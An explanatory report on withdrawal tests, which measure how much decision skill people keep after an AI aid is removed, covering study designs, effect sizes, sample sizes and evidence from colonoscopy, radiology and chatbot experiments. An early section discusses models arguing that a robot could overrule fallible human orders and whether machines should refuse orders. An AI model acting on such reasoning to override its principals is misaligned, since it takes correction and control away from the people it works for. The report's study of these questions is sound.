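# Decision performance after an AI aid is withdrawn, as a test of retained capacity

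## Why remove an aid to see what its user can do

In a withdrawal test, researchers take an aid away from its users and measure how well they now do the task alone. The aid can be any device or system that does part of a task for its user, such as software that marks polyps during a colonoscopy, an autopilot, a satellite navigator or a chatbot. The researchers compare the users' scores with a baseline from before they had the aid, or with the scores of a control group. They want to know how much ability the users still have, which they can't tell from everyday results because people obtain those with the aid running.

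The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes CheXpert, a system that gives radiologists its own assessment of each chest X-ray. When a radiologist disagreed with it, she could only choose between its statistical best guess and her own expert judgement. Suppose her hospital reviews a year of her reports and finds them excellent. She might have got nearly all of them right by herself, or she might have been a fine reader five years ago who has since come to rely on the software. The reports would look the same in either case, so the hospital has to test her on X-rays without the software to find out.

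It is similarly unclear whether an official who makes good decisions after talking them over with a chatbot could make them as well without it. The answer is relevant to an old worry about obedient machines.

### Obedient machines and the quality of orders

An AI's principal is the person or body it acts for and whose instructions it follows. An AI that does exactly what its principal orders will carry out the principal's mistakes along with the good ideas.

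Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, put this into mathematics. In their model a human gives an order at each step, and a robot (their word for any autonomous system) decides whether to follow it. Both want the same thing, but only the human knows what that thing is, and the robot has to infer it from the orders. The human is also fallible. She picks an order with probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the value of the action and β measures how noisy her choices are. With β close to zero she always orders the best action; as β grows, her orders approach random picks. The quantity of interest is the robot's "autonomy advantage":

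Δ = E[R(robot's action) − R(human's order)]

Δ is the average extra reward from what the robot does compared with what the human literally ordered. A robot that always obeys has Δ = 0, so its results can never be better than its owner's decisions. A robot that acts on the best possible estimate of what the human wants never has a negative Δ, and its Δ is positive whenever the human is less than perfectly rational.

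Milli and colleagues want designers, for now, to err on the side of obedience, although one could read the proof as a reason for machines to overrule people more often. The proof assumes that the robot has a correct model of human preferences and behaviour, which it almost certainly won't have. A robot whose model leaves out something the human cares about can do worse than one that simply obeys. The argument is still open nine years later. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) ask again whether a machine should ever refuse an order. They see problems on both sides, because these machines exist to do our bidding and a machine that refuses may itself be wrong.

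Another way to ease the trade-off is to keep the machine obedient and improve the human's orders. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot obeys blindly if and only if the human is rational. In the long run, the better the human's orders, the less anyone loses by having a machine follow them. In the model, improving the orders means lowering β.

That is roughly the hope behind AI advisers, meaning AI systems that give a principal information, recommendations or reasons before a decision. *Design Sketches*, an outline of such tools by the research organisation Forethought, starts from a persistent gap between how well people could decide and how well they do. It explains the gap partly by the effort learning takes and the scarcity of attention. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber considers rival decision-makers in a race to build powerful AI. If they all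 consult excellent strategic advice, and know that the others are consulting it too, he thinks an adversarial game could become a cooperative one, though he does not claim that events would go exactly that way.

β can fall because the principal has come to understand the matter better, in which case she would still give better orders next month without the adviser. It can also fall because the adviser supplied the good order and the principal passed it on, in which case her own judgement is no better than before, and may be worse. While the adviser is running, nobody can tell from the orders alone which has happened. In the second case, the human at the top of the chain has only approved the adviser's recommendation, which is not what people who favour obedient AI hoped for.

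A user's own ability matters when the aid may be missing or wrong, or when checking the aid is part of the user's job. In other cases, it often doesn't matter as long as the orders are good. Nobody asks an accountant to prove herself without a spreadsheet, and a principal who decides well with help is better than one who decides badly without it. But a principal with an AI adviser nearly always has the job of checking it. She can accept or reject its advice, and choosing sensibly requires some judgement that did not come from the adviser.

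### Aided performance, unaided performance and what remains

Aided performance is how well a person does a task with an aid, such as how well a driver finds a new address using satellite navigation. Unaided performance is how well the same person does the task without the aid, such as when the driver's phone battery dies.

Retained capacity is the ability to do a task alone after a period of using an aid. Someone who has relied on a calculator for twenty years and can still divide a restaurant bill by hand has retained that much arithmetic. Unaided performance is the evidence for retained capacity, but a score on a particular day can drop for reasons that have little to do with lasting ability.

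A low score without the aid may mean that the person has lost an ability or never had it. Deskilling is the loss of an ability, as when a driver who used to parallel park without thinking can't do it any more after years with a parking assistant. Missed learning is the failure to gain an ability that practice without the aid would have given. For example, a child who has written everything with a spellchecker may never have learnt to spell "necessary".

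Medical writers usually call the second of these never-skilling. Greengrass (2026) uses the term in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, a conceptual paper about doctors and diagnostic AI, and adds mis-skilling, in which a clinician absorbs the AI's errors into her own later reasoning. Teachers tend to think of never-skilling as a danger for students, and the commentary *AI In Dental Education* defines it as happening during formative training. Greengrass thinks it can happen to anyone, however senior, though he says this still needs testing. A consultant with decades of experience is still a novice when she meets an unfamiliar presentation. If the software supplies the diagnosis before she has worked through the alternatives, she may never form the mental pattern that would let her recognise the disease next time. Such cases may also be the ones where doctors most want help.

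A single unaided test may not show whether a person has lost an ability or never had it, since she can't do the task in either case. To tell the difference, we need to know what she could do before. If we don't, Greengrass suggests watching how quickly she learns the task, because memory research gives reason to expect that someone who once had the ability will recover it faster than someone who never had it will acquire it.

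### Where the idea comes from

The worry about unused skill long predates chatbots. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about operators of automated industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Her starting point was that designers automate a process because they think the human operator is unreliable, then leave that operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These usually include taking over when something goes wrong.

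Physical skills deteriorate without use, particularly the fine sense of how much to adjust and when. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing back and forth around the target. After years of watching an automatic system, a formerly experienced operator may control the process like an inexperienced one. She also has to take over when the process is going wrong and requires unusual actions, so she needs more skill than average.

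Bainbridge saw the same problem in thinking. People retrieve knowledge efficiently when they use it often, and working knowledge of a plant develops only through use, with feedback on whether it was right. Classroom teaching does not replace this. She also noticed that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. That is missed learning, though she had no name for it. (Where Bainbridge writes "deskilled" she means a job reduced to monitoring. Here the word describes a loss in the person.)

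Two of Bainbridge's remarks apply to advisers almost word for word. She wrote that operators who follow a computer's advice react more slowly than if they had worked out the actions themselves, and that they get "no practice in being 'intelligent'". She also described an impossible task, in which a human must check decisions that a computer makes because human judgement isn't good enough. It isn't clear whose decision should stand when the two differ. The radiologist with her two options is in a similar position, although a doctor who can still read an X-ray well at least has a sound judgement of her own to weigh against the aid's advice.

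In 1983, Bainbridge described a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how important skill is to people, partly because skilled operators know that they can take over. Her paper gives good reasons to expect skills to fade, but it contains no measurements of how far or how fast they fade, which is what withdrawal tests are for.

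The educational psychologists Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991), in *Partners in Cognition*, distinguished effects *with* a technology, which occur while a person is using it, from effects *of* it, the "cognitive residue" that the person keeps afterwards. Salomon (1998), in *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies*, gave the example of a metronome: playing the piano more rhythmically while it ticks is an effect with, and a generally better sense of rhythm from such practice is an effect of. A withdrawal test measures the second kind of effect. Salomon and his co-authors had mostly gains in mind, and they thought that both kinds of effect depend on whether the user engages mindfully with the technology. But the residue could also be negative, as when a pianist comes to rely on the metronome and keeps worse time without it.

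Salomon and colleagues also raised the best objection to withdrawal tests, which is that ability may belong to the person and the tool together. On that view, testing a person without her tools measures her in a condition that seldom occurs at work. Perkins (1993) developed this view, treating human thinking as spread across other people, symbols and objects as well as the brain, and wrote mainly about "effects with". The objection is strong if the question is how good next year's decisions will be with the adviser available throughout, since the principal and the adviser should then be measured as a pair. It has much less force when the question is whether the principal could notice that the adviser had gone wrong, because the adviser's own reliability is then in doubt.

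The third source is research on learning. Psychologists found long ago that how well someone does during practice is a poor guide to what she has learnt. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews this work. It defines learning as relatively permanent changes in knowledge or behaviour that support later retention and use in new settings, and performance as the temporary fluctuations observed during practice or immediately after it.

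In the classic demonstration, from 1930, Tolman and Honzik put three groups of rats into a maze every day for 17 days. One group always found food at the end, one never did, and the third found food only from day 11. Until then the third group made as many errors as the rats that got nothing, but afterwards its errors fell at once to about the level of the regularly fed rats. The animals had been learning the maze all along without showing it. Soderstrom and Bjork give a human example, in which a newcomer to a city who rides the bus to work each day may learn the route, but nobody will know until she has to drive. This example is a useful corrective to Bainbridge because the passenger still learned something while someone else drove for months. Taking an aid away can therefore reveal an ability as well as the lack of one.

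Soderstrom and Bjork give strong reasons not to replace the test with people's own reports of what they have learnt. In one experiment, people studied pairs of words and predicted how many they would remember. They made the same predictions whether the test was to come immediately, a day later or a week later, but actual recall fell as the delay grew. In another study, British postal workers who learnt a new keyboard task in spread-out sessions kept the skill better than colleagues who crammed. Yet they were less satisfied with their training because they felt they were falling behind, as indeed they were during the training. People judge what they have learnt by how well they are performing at the time, so an aid that improves their performance can also lead them to overestimate what they could do without it.

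Most of this research compares ways of practising, and none of the experiments just described gave people a machine that does part of the task, so applying it to AI advice is an extrapolation. Greengrass makes that extrapolation for doctors, warning that assisted performance does not reliably show what a clinician has learnt from a case. The direct evidence on aids comes from medicine (chiefly colonoscopy and radiology), aviation, and studies of how people find their way. The rest comes from experiments in which researchers give people a chatbot or another decision-support tool and then take it away.

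## How a withdrawal test is designed and scored

A complete withdrawal test has five steps. Researchers first measure how well people do a task without the aid. They then let those people use the aid for a period, which can last ten minutes in a laboratory or several months in a hospital. After that they take the aid away, test the same people again, and compare the scores with those of a control group that never had it. Real studies often skip a step, which leaves room for other explanations of the result.

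In the invented example below, one group of junior doctors reads X-rays with AI software for six months while a control group reads them without it. The marks are out of 100.

| Score | Who, when and how | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| U0 | Software group, before the six months, without the software | 70 |
| A | Software group, at the end of the six months, with the software | 82 |
| U1 | Software group, after the six months, without the software | 66 |
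| V0 | Control group, at the same time as U0 | 70 |
| V1 | Control group, at the same time as U1 | 74 |

Three quantities follow from these scores:

- The aid's benefit: A − U0 = 82 − 70 = 12
- The dependence gap: A − U1 = 82 − 66 = 16
- The change in retained capacity: (U1 − U0) − (V1 − V0) = (66 − 70) − (74 − 70) = −8

The software group ended up 8 points worse at reading X-rays unaided than they would have been if they had never had the software. They lost 4 points of the skill they started with and missed the 4 points that the control group gained from six months of unaided practice.

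This split assumes that the control group's skill improved. Suppose instead that anyone who sits the test a second time scores 4 points higher from knowing the format. The software group would have gained those 4 points too, so their skill must have dropped by 8 points for their score to drop by 4. The total is −8 in either case, so it is safer to report than the split.

The change in retained capacity can be negative even when every group improves. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had people put six objects in order from five clues. Participants worked alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without help from a simulated AI, then alone again. Each request for help revealed the correct place of one object but lost the participant some points. Between the first and last phases, the number of correctly placed objects per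 minute rose by 1.95 for people with no AI, by 1.66 for those who lost many points per request, and by 1.32 for those who lost few. The change in retained capacity for the group that lost few points per request was therefore 1.32 − 1.95 = −0.63, all of it missed learning. The evidence for this difference is weak, since it would not pass the usual two-sided test at the 5% level.

In the final phase of this experiment, all three groups placed about the same number of objects correctly, but the low-price group took 112 seconds per puzzle and the group without AI took 92. Counting only correct answers would have missed this difference. A detection rate has a different weakness, because it can fall simply when people become more cautious about calling something a polyp.

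### Why a large dependence gap proves no loss

The dependence gap is the sum of the aid's benefit and the users' own decline:

A − U1 = (A − U0) + (U0 − U1)

The gap between scores with and without the aid is the number of points the aid adds to users' original score plus the number their own skill has fallen. In the example, 16 = 12 + 4. A very good aid therefore produces a large gap even if its users have lost nothing. A short-sighted driver might read 95% of road signs with her glasses and 30% without them. If she also read 30% before she owned glasses, the gap is 65 points and she has lost no ability. A poor aid can produce a small gap even if its users have lost considerable skill. If software adds 1 point and its users' own skill falls by 8, the gap is only 9.

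The gap is still worth knowing because it is how far results will drop when the software fails. But nobody can calculate it from aided scores alone. When Wu and colleagues predicted people's final unaided scores from their middle-phase scores, the predictions were too high for those who had asked the AI for help and slightly too low for those who had not.

### Designs and the bias each one admits

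The simplest study tests people before they get an aid and again afterwards, which yields U1 − U0. Anything else that changed over the same months can also affect the result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists time trends, a different mix of patients and the season as possible explanations for the fall in unaided detection at Polish colonoscopy clinics. Practice biases the comparison the other way. In the puzzle experiment, people who never asked for help improved from 2.03 to 3.86 correct objects per minute in about an hour. A before-and-after study of the AI users alone would have shown a large improvement, and researchers might have credited the AI.

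Some studies measure the same people with the aid and then without it, which yields only the dependence gap unless there is also a baseline from before the aid was introduced. With a baseline, each person serves as her own control, so lasting differences between people don't affect the comparison. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, used this three-phase design in Norway and pointed out its main weakness, which is that doctors may get better or worse over time regardless of the aid. For example, a trainee who gains skill from experience and loses some to the software may look unchanged.

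Random assignment deals with this best. If chance decides who gets the aid, U0 and V0 will be about equal, so the researchers can give everyone the same unaided test and compare U1 with V1. In the example, 66 − 74 gives the same −8.

Excluding participants after random assignment can bias the comparison between groups. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people fraction problems, some with a chatbot that already had the solutions, and then three more problems to solve alone. In their first experiment they excluded anyone who had solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but people with the chatbot could reach 3 by copying its answers. The screening removed 43 of the 163 controls and only 6 of the 191 people with AI, so it removed far more of the weakest participants from the control group. On the final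 problems the AI group solved 57% and the controls 74%. In a second experiment the researchers screened everyone with an unaided pretest before introducing the chatbot. This excluded similar shares of both groups, and the AI group solved 71% and the controls 77%. The researchers changed other things as well, so the screening may not account for all of the drop in the gap from 17 points to 6, but the smaller gap is more trustworthy.

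Controls can also use the aid in secret. In *Borrowed or kept?*, an essay-writing experiment, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) excluded 69 of the 328 people in their no-AI group because their prose looked like a chatbot's. The researchers admit that nobody knows how accurate such judgements are, and they could apply them to only one group. They therefore put the excluded people back one at a time, starting with the lowest scores, the order most damaging to their conclusion. The shortfall they had found among people told to adopt the AI's text started at 0.38 points on a seven-point scale and never fell below 0.29. However, the unaided essay came only 15 to 20 minutes after the aided one, and keeping a control group away from a popular tool for a year would be much harder.

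A clinic could instead toss a coin every morning to decide whether the software runs that day. The aided and unaided cases would then come from the same doctors in the same season, so the design measures the current dependence gap well. It is less suited to measuring retained capacity, because the doctors never go long without the aid and get regular practice working unaided, which may preserve the skill that the researchers suspect is fading. Drug trials in which each patient takes both treatments in turn have a similar problem. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects*, a paper on pain trials, warns that this design may not be feasible when a treatment has a lasting effect, which is what a withdrawal test is meant to detect.

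Comparing heavy users with light users is cheap, since usage logs already exist, but it is the least trustworthy design because people choose how much to use the aid. The second fraction experiment shows how far this can mislead. Some people had the chatbot and said they never used it, and they solved 89% of the final problems. The controls, who had no chatbot, solved 77%. Since neither group used AI, it can't explain those 12 points, and the people who declined help were presumably more able or more motivated. Those who mainly asked the chatbot for answers solved 65%. Anyone who compared them with the abstainers would have put the cost of AI at 24 points, four times the 6 points from the randomised comparison. (The 6 points probably understate the effect on people who leaned on the chatbot, because the AI group includes those who ignored it.)

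Most of these experiments test people once, immediately after the aid is withdrawn. *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, a study of AI-assisted student writing, notes that such a test measures performance once AI is withdrawn, not retention over time. To find out whether a drop lasts, researchers can test again after a washout period, a stretch of time without the aid. What people do during that period affects the result. If they do the task by hand every day, they are retraining, and a recovered score shows that they could regain the skill quickly, not that they never lost it. If they don't do the task at all, they may get worse from lack of practice. The control group should therefore spend the washout period in the same way.

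### Making the two tests comparable

Researchers have to decide whether to warn participants that they will lose the aid. Liu, Christian and colleagues removed their chatbot without warning. Wu's participants knew from the instructions that help would be available only in the middle phase. A warning lets people prepare, for instance by using the aided period as training, so an announced test suits a planned withdrawal. A surprise test is closer to an outage or to an adviser turning out to be wrong.

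A surprise test also measures the disruption of losing a tool partway through a task. In the second fraction experiment, the researchers gave the control group a sidebar with worked solutions to the pretest problems, which they had already seen, and removed it when they removed the other group's chatbot. Both groups therefore lost a tool, although losing the old solutions was surely less disruptive than losing a chatbot that could answer every problem.

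The unaided cases must also be as hard as the cases they are compared with. In the first two phases of the Norwegian trial, doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 56% of patients who came for surveillance and in 16% of those with inflammatory bowel disease. A modest shift in the mix of patients could therefore look like a change in skill. Researchers can adjust for age, sex and the reason for the visit, but only if the clinic recorded them. Experimenters have more control over difficulty. Liu, Guo and colleagues used two essay topics, a ban on cars in city centres and a four-day week. Half the participants wrote about cars in the first phase and the four-day week in the second, and the other half did the reverse, so a harder topic could not favour either phase. The raters did not know which condition or phase an essay came from.

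Regression to the mean is a less obvious source of error. Anyone's score on one day is partly luck, and people with extreme scores tend to score closer to average next time. Suppose a hospital gives new software to last year's ten best readers. Some of them are excellent and some had a lucky year, so their average will probably fall even if the software does nothing, which will look like deskilling. If the hospital gives it to the ten worst readers, their average will probably rise, which may hide a real loss of skill. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that people easily mistake regression to the mean for the effect of a programme when they have no equivalent comparison group. The hospital should pick twenty top readers, give the software to ten of them at random, and compare the two groups.

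Luck at baseline also affects the formula for the change in retained capacity. If the aided group happens to have a bad day at the first test, its later score will rise on its own, and U1 − U0 will make the aid look harmless or even helpful. Comparing only the final scores goes wrong in the other direction, because a group that starts lower by chance usually finishes a little lower too. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* recommends a method called analysis of covariance, which amounts to fitting this equation:

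final score = a + b × baseline score + c × (1 if the person had the aid, 0 if not)

Here c is the estimated effect of the aid, and b is the weight given to the baseline, estimated from the data. Setting b to 1 gives the simple difference in changes from the example, and setting it to 0 ignores the baseline. The true value usually lies between 0 and 1. The example gives −8 whatever the value of b because both groups started at 70.

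### How many cases a test needs

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers commonly aim for 80%, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give a formula for comparing two rates, P1 and P2. Leaving clustering aside for the moment, the number of cases in each phase is

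m = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [P1(1 − P1) + P2(1 − P2)] / (P1 − P2)²

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power. The Polish study found that detection fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. For those rates the formula gives 7.85 × 0.377 / 0.0036, or about 822, and a slightly more exact version gives 825. So it takes about 825 colonoscopies before and another 825 after to have a good chance of detecting a fall of 6 percentage points. Because the difference is squared, a fall half as large needs roughly four times as many.

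The formula assumes that every case is independent of the others, which is false when a few doctors do all the work. Fifty colonoscopies by one careful doctor say a lot about her and less about doctors in general. Statisticians measure this with the intracluster correlation ρ, the share of all the variation that comes from differences between doctors. Where each doctor contributes n cases, the required number grows by a factor called the design effect:

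1 + (n − 1)ρ

For illustration, if ρ is 0.02 and each doctor handles 50 cases, the design effect is 1.98, and the required number of cases rises from 825 to about 1,630. Each additional case from the same doctor helps less than the last, so recruiting more doctors is usually better than adding cases per doctor.

That calculation applies when different doctors work in the two phases. If the same doctors work in both, their lasting differences cancel. Arnup, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the cluster randomised crossover design*, explain that one kind of variation remains, because the same hospital department (or here the same doctor) also varies from one period to the next. They describe it with a second correlation, η, between cases from the same cluster in different periods. The design effect becomes

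1 + (n − 1)ρ − nη

With η = 0.015, also an invented figure, the design effect falls from 1.98 to 1.23, and the study needs about 1,015 cases per phase. If each doctor handles 50 cases per phase, 21 doctors are enough if they all take part in both phases. Using different doctors in each phase would require 33 per phase, or 66 in all. Even with the same doctors in both phases, the study needs a control group to account for changes that affect all of them at once, such as a new kind of patient or a better endoscope.

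### When a test finds no significant change

An ordinary significance test assumes that nothing has changed and rejects that assumption only if the data would be unlikely under it. A nonsignificant result may mean that nothing changed, or that the study was too small to detect a change. Researchers often confuse the two. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports from the 1990s that investigated whether two treatments were equivalent or concluded that they were. In 59 of them, researchers had claimed equivalence because an ordinary test found no significant difference.

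The confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, is more informative than statistical significance alone. Before using AI, the experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial found polyps in about 28% of patients. The change in that rate after the AI was removed was not significant, but the interval ran from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2.

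To show that people have kept their skill, researchers need to set a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss they would accept. Cuzick and Sasieni (2022), in *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials*, explain that the whole interval must then lie above that margin. Here are four invented results, read against a margin of 3 points:

| Estimated change | 95% interval | What it means |
|---|---|---|
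| −1 | −6 to +4 | Inconclusive, since a loss of 6 points is still possible |
| −1 | −2.5 to +0.5 | Any loss is smaller than the margin |
| −2 | −2.8 to −1.2 | A real loss, but an acceptable one |
| −6 | −8.5 to −3.5 | A real loss, and too large to accept |

A change of −2 with a narrow interval looks odd because the users are certainly worse but also "non-inferior". *A clinician's guide to the assessment and interpretation of noninferiority trials* says such cases are unlikely except in very large studies. They are a good reason to choose the margin carefully and before seeing the data, since afterwards it is easy to find one that the result meets. Liu, Guo and colleagues had set their margin after seeing the data, so they dropped it and reported the interval.

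Ruling out a small loss takes many cases. If the true detection rate stays at 28.4%, the test needs nearly 3,550 cases in each phase to rule out a loss of 3 percentage points with 80% power, before any allowance for clustering. This figure comes from the same formula, with the margin in place of P1 − P2.

The right margin depends on what the unaided skill is for. The doctors in the first example score 8 points higher than the control group with the software and 8 points lower without it. Judged by average score alone, the software is worth having if it is unavailable less than half the time, so a hospital whose software is rarely down could tolerate a fairly large loss of unaided skill. But if the hospital also expects its doctors to catch the software's mistakes, they need that skill on every case, and the margin should be much tighter.

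## What can cause lower performance after an aid is removed

In the invented example, the junior doctors scored 8 points lower than the control group when they read X-rays without the software. They may have forgotten, or never learnt, what some diseases look like. Or they may know the diseases but look at the wrong part of the image, hurry through the hard cases, or hesitate to report a shadow that no software has marked. The hospital needs to know which happened because the remedies differ. Doctors who have forgotten a skill need practice, while those who have become too hesitant may only need someone to tell them so.

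### Decay through disuse

People gradually lose skills they don't use, and an aid that takes over part of a job can leave its users with no reason to practise that part. If this is the cause, they will score below their own baseline after the aid is removed. Their scores should recover slowly, but relearning the task should take less time than learning it did.

The evidence for fast relearning goes back more than a century, to psychologists who experimented on themselves. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) describes one who practised typewriting for 50 days, stopped for just over two years, then retrained for 11 days. Another practised for five months and returned to the typewriter 25 years later, then again after 50 years, when he was over 80. In these early studies, people usually came back below their old level but relearned faster than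 they had first learnt. The samples were tiny and the tasks were simple.

Later researchers had enough studies to estimate how much people forget. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined results from 53 articles in which people learnt a skill, stopped using it, and then took a test. They expressed each change as an effect size:

d = (average score after the break − average score right after training) / standard deviation

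With a d of −1, the average person after the break does worse than about 84% of people did right after training. Their averages were:

| Time without using the skill | Results combined | Average d |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | 0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
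| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

The table shows that people lose a lot of a newly learnt skill when they stop using it. It is not a forgetting curve, because each row combines different studies of different tasks. If it were, people would know more after two months than after ten days. Only three results cover breaks of more than a year.

Arthur and colleagues also compared types of task, pooling breaks of all lengths. The average d was −1.15 for cognitive tasks, such as problem solving and decision making, and −0.75 for physical ones. It was −1.00 where researchers measured accuracy and −0.32 where they measured speed. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis limited to research relevant to workplace training, found a smaller average loss of −0.38 and no clear linear relation between the loss and the length of the break. Decay was greatest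 for tasks with moderate cognitive demands and hardly any physical demands, and much office work fits this description. Complex tasks showed only modest decay, so expert judgement may not fade fastest.

Tatel's own meta-analysis covers only skills with a physical component, but it includes more studies with long breaks. With each month of little or no use, d fell by 0.08 for accuracy and 0.06 for speed. On the fitted line for accuracy, d is −0.48 at three months, −0.72 at six months and −1.18 at a year. Someone who scored higher than 90% of her group right after training would, after 9 to 12 months, beat only about 61% of the group's original scores. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a journal article on the same 457 reports, estimates that people lose half of their training gains after about 6.5 months for accuracy and 13 months for speed.

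These rates probably overstate how much skill an experienced user loses while relying on an aid. Most participants in these studies had only just learnt the skill, whereas a senior radiologist has practised hers for decades. Participants also stopped using the skill almost completely, while a doctor with polyp-detecting software still examines the bowel every working day. Tatel found that accuracy declined more slowly when people could occasionally perform the task during the break.

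A change in test conditions could also lower performance. Arthur and colleagues found an average d of −0.94 in studies that tested people in the original setting and −2.07 in studies that changed the place or the procedure. Only four results came from changed conditions, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. Still, switching off software that someone has used for a year changes the conditions of her work, and she may do worse at first for that reason alone.

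Tatel also points out that people relearn during the test. If a golfer misses her first putt by two feet and then sinks the next nine, her average understates how much she had forgotten. A clinic that averages three months of colonoscopies after switching off its software has the same problem. Researchers who want to measure decay should report the first unaided cases separately.

### Missed learning and the guidance hypothesis

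Missed learning leaves people's unaided performance unchanged. If it were the only cause in the X-ray example, the software group would score 70 both before and after the six months, while the control group would rise to 74. Without a control group, researchers would find no change and might conclude that the software was harmless. *A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction* uses the term "autopilot performance" to describe learners who produce good work with AI, seldom plan or check that work themselves, and do poorly without AI.

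Motor learning researchers have argued about a similar effect since 1984, when Salmoni and colleagues published the guidance hypothesis. It holds that feedback helps learners when they use it to reduce their errors and harms them when they come to rely on it. People who get feedback after every attempt should therefore do better during practice than people who get it less often, but worse afterwards (McKay, Hussien and colleagues, 2021, *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*).

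In *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning*, Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite (1994) had people practise moving to a target. Some received physical guidance, and others were told only how accurate they had been. In each group, some people got this help often and others got it less and less as practice went on. Those who had frequent physical guidance remembered the movement worst. In a test of how well the skill transferred, the two groups that had frequent help of either kind were the least accurate.

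However, Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) list several experiments in which constant feedback did not harm learning. In *Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning*, 27 people practised a complex movement for two days and took a test without feedback on the third. Those who had received feedback on every attempt did better than those who had received none, and those who had received it on half their attempts came in between. *More Feedback Is Better than Less* reports that people learning to coordinate the joints of an arm remembered the pattern better after constant sound feedback than after feedback half the time.

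A balance experiment from 2024, *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning*, compared feedback on 0%, 33%, 67% and 100% of attempts. Only the 67% group improved, which the researchers took as support for the guidance hypothesis. This is weak support because an improvement in one group and none in another does not prove that the groups differ. The preregistered *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* found no significant change in the effect of less frequent feedback between tests taken immediately and tests taken about a day later, although the usual account is that the benefit depends on when people take the test.

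So the hypothesis is poorly supported as a general law about feedback. But most of the contrary evidence concerns information about how a movement went, and the learner still had to produce the movement herself. Physical guidance does part of the task for her, so it is closer to what this report calls an aid, and it had the worst result in the experiment by Winstein and colleagues. By analogy, software that marks a polyp before the doctor has found it should hinder learning more than software that afterwards points out what she missed. One experiment on arm movements is weak evidence for this prediction, but the prediction would be easy to test.

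### Whether users would notice

In *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) apply research on skill disuse to AI. They cite evidence that unused skills fade, and that cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones. In aviation, several studies suggest that pilots who fly with more automation do worse without it. An autopilot follows fixed rules and usually hands control back when conditions become abnormal, while AI assistants take over more of the thinking, including recognising patterns and recommending what to do. The researchers therefore expect regular users of AI assistants to lose more skill than users of ordinary automation.

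They also suspect that people won't notice the loss. Someone who hasn't played the piano for ten years knows that she is out of practice. A surgeon with an AI assistant operates every week and her patients do well, so she has no obvious reason to doubt her skill, even if the assistant now guides her through the difficult anatomy. Learners could similarly think that they understand a subject more deeply than they do, or that they have considered every possibility when they have considered only the ones the AI offered.

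In 2024, only the first part of this argument had direct evidence, from research on disuse and studies of automation. Macnamara and colleagues knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skills, and they left users' awareness as a question for future work. The claim that AI causes faster decay than an autopilot was an inference that depends on cognitive skills fading faster. The modest decay in complex tasks makes that less certain for expert judgement.

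The claim that doctors don't notice their skill decaying seems more plausible, since Soderstrom and Bjork's review showed that people judge what they have learnt by how well they are doing at the time. Researchers could easily check the claim by asking doctors to predict their unaided scores before the test. If skill had decayed unnoticed, the doctors who had used the software would overestimate their scores by more than the control group.

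### Changed attention

Suppose a colonoscopist has worked for a year with software that draws a box around each suspected polyp. She may have stopped searching the edges of the picture because she expects the software to mark any polyps there. When the software is removed, she misses polyps she would recognise at once if she looked at them. Her detection rate should drop sharply and then recover quickly as she starts searching the whole picture again. The quick recovery is a guess, because a searching habit that took years to form might take a long time to come back. In that case, the scores alone would look like ordinary skill decay.

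Eye tracking can help to separate the two. *Eye tracking technology in endoscopy*, a review of 19 studies, describes one in which 18 endoscopists wore eye-tracking glasses for two minutes while withdrawing the instrument. Those who looked more at the outer parts of the view tended to have higher polyp detection rates. This is only a correlation, and better endoscopists may differ in many other ways, but it is a reason to worry about an aid that draws the eyes away from the edges.

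*Identifying key mechanisms leading to visual recognition errors for missed colorectal polyps* classifies missed polyps by whether the participant looked at them. The researchers showed images containing known polyps to seven trainees and four medical students who had never performed an endoscopy. They counted a miss as a gaze error if the participant never fixed her eyes on the polyp, and as a cognitive error if she looked straight at it but did not mark it. The participants were beginners, not people who had just lost an aid, but the same method would work in a withdrawal test. A rise in gaze errors would point to changed attention, and a rise in cognitive errors to a loss of the ability to recognise polyps.

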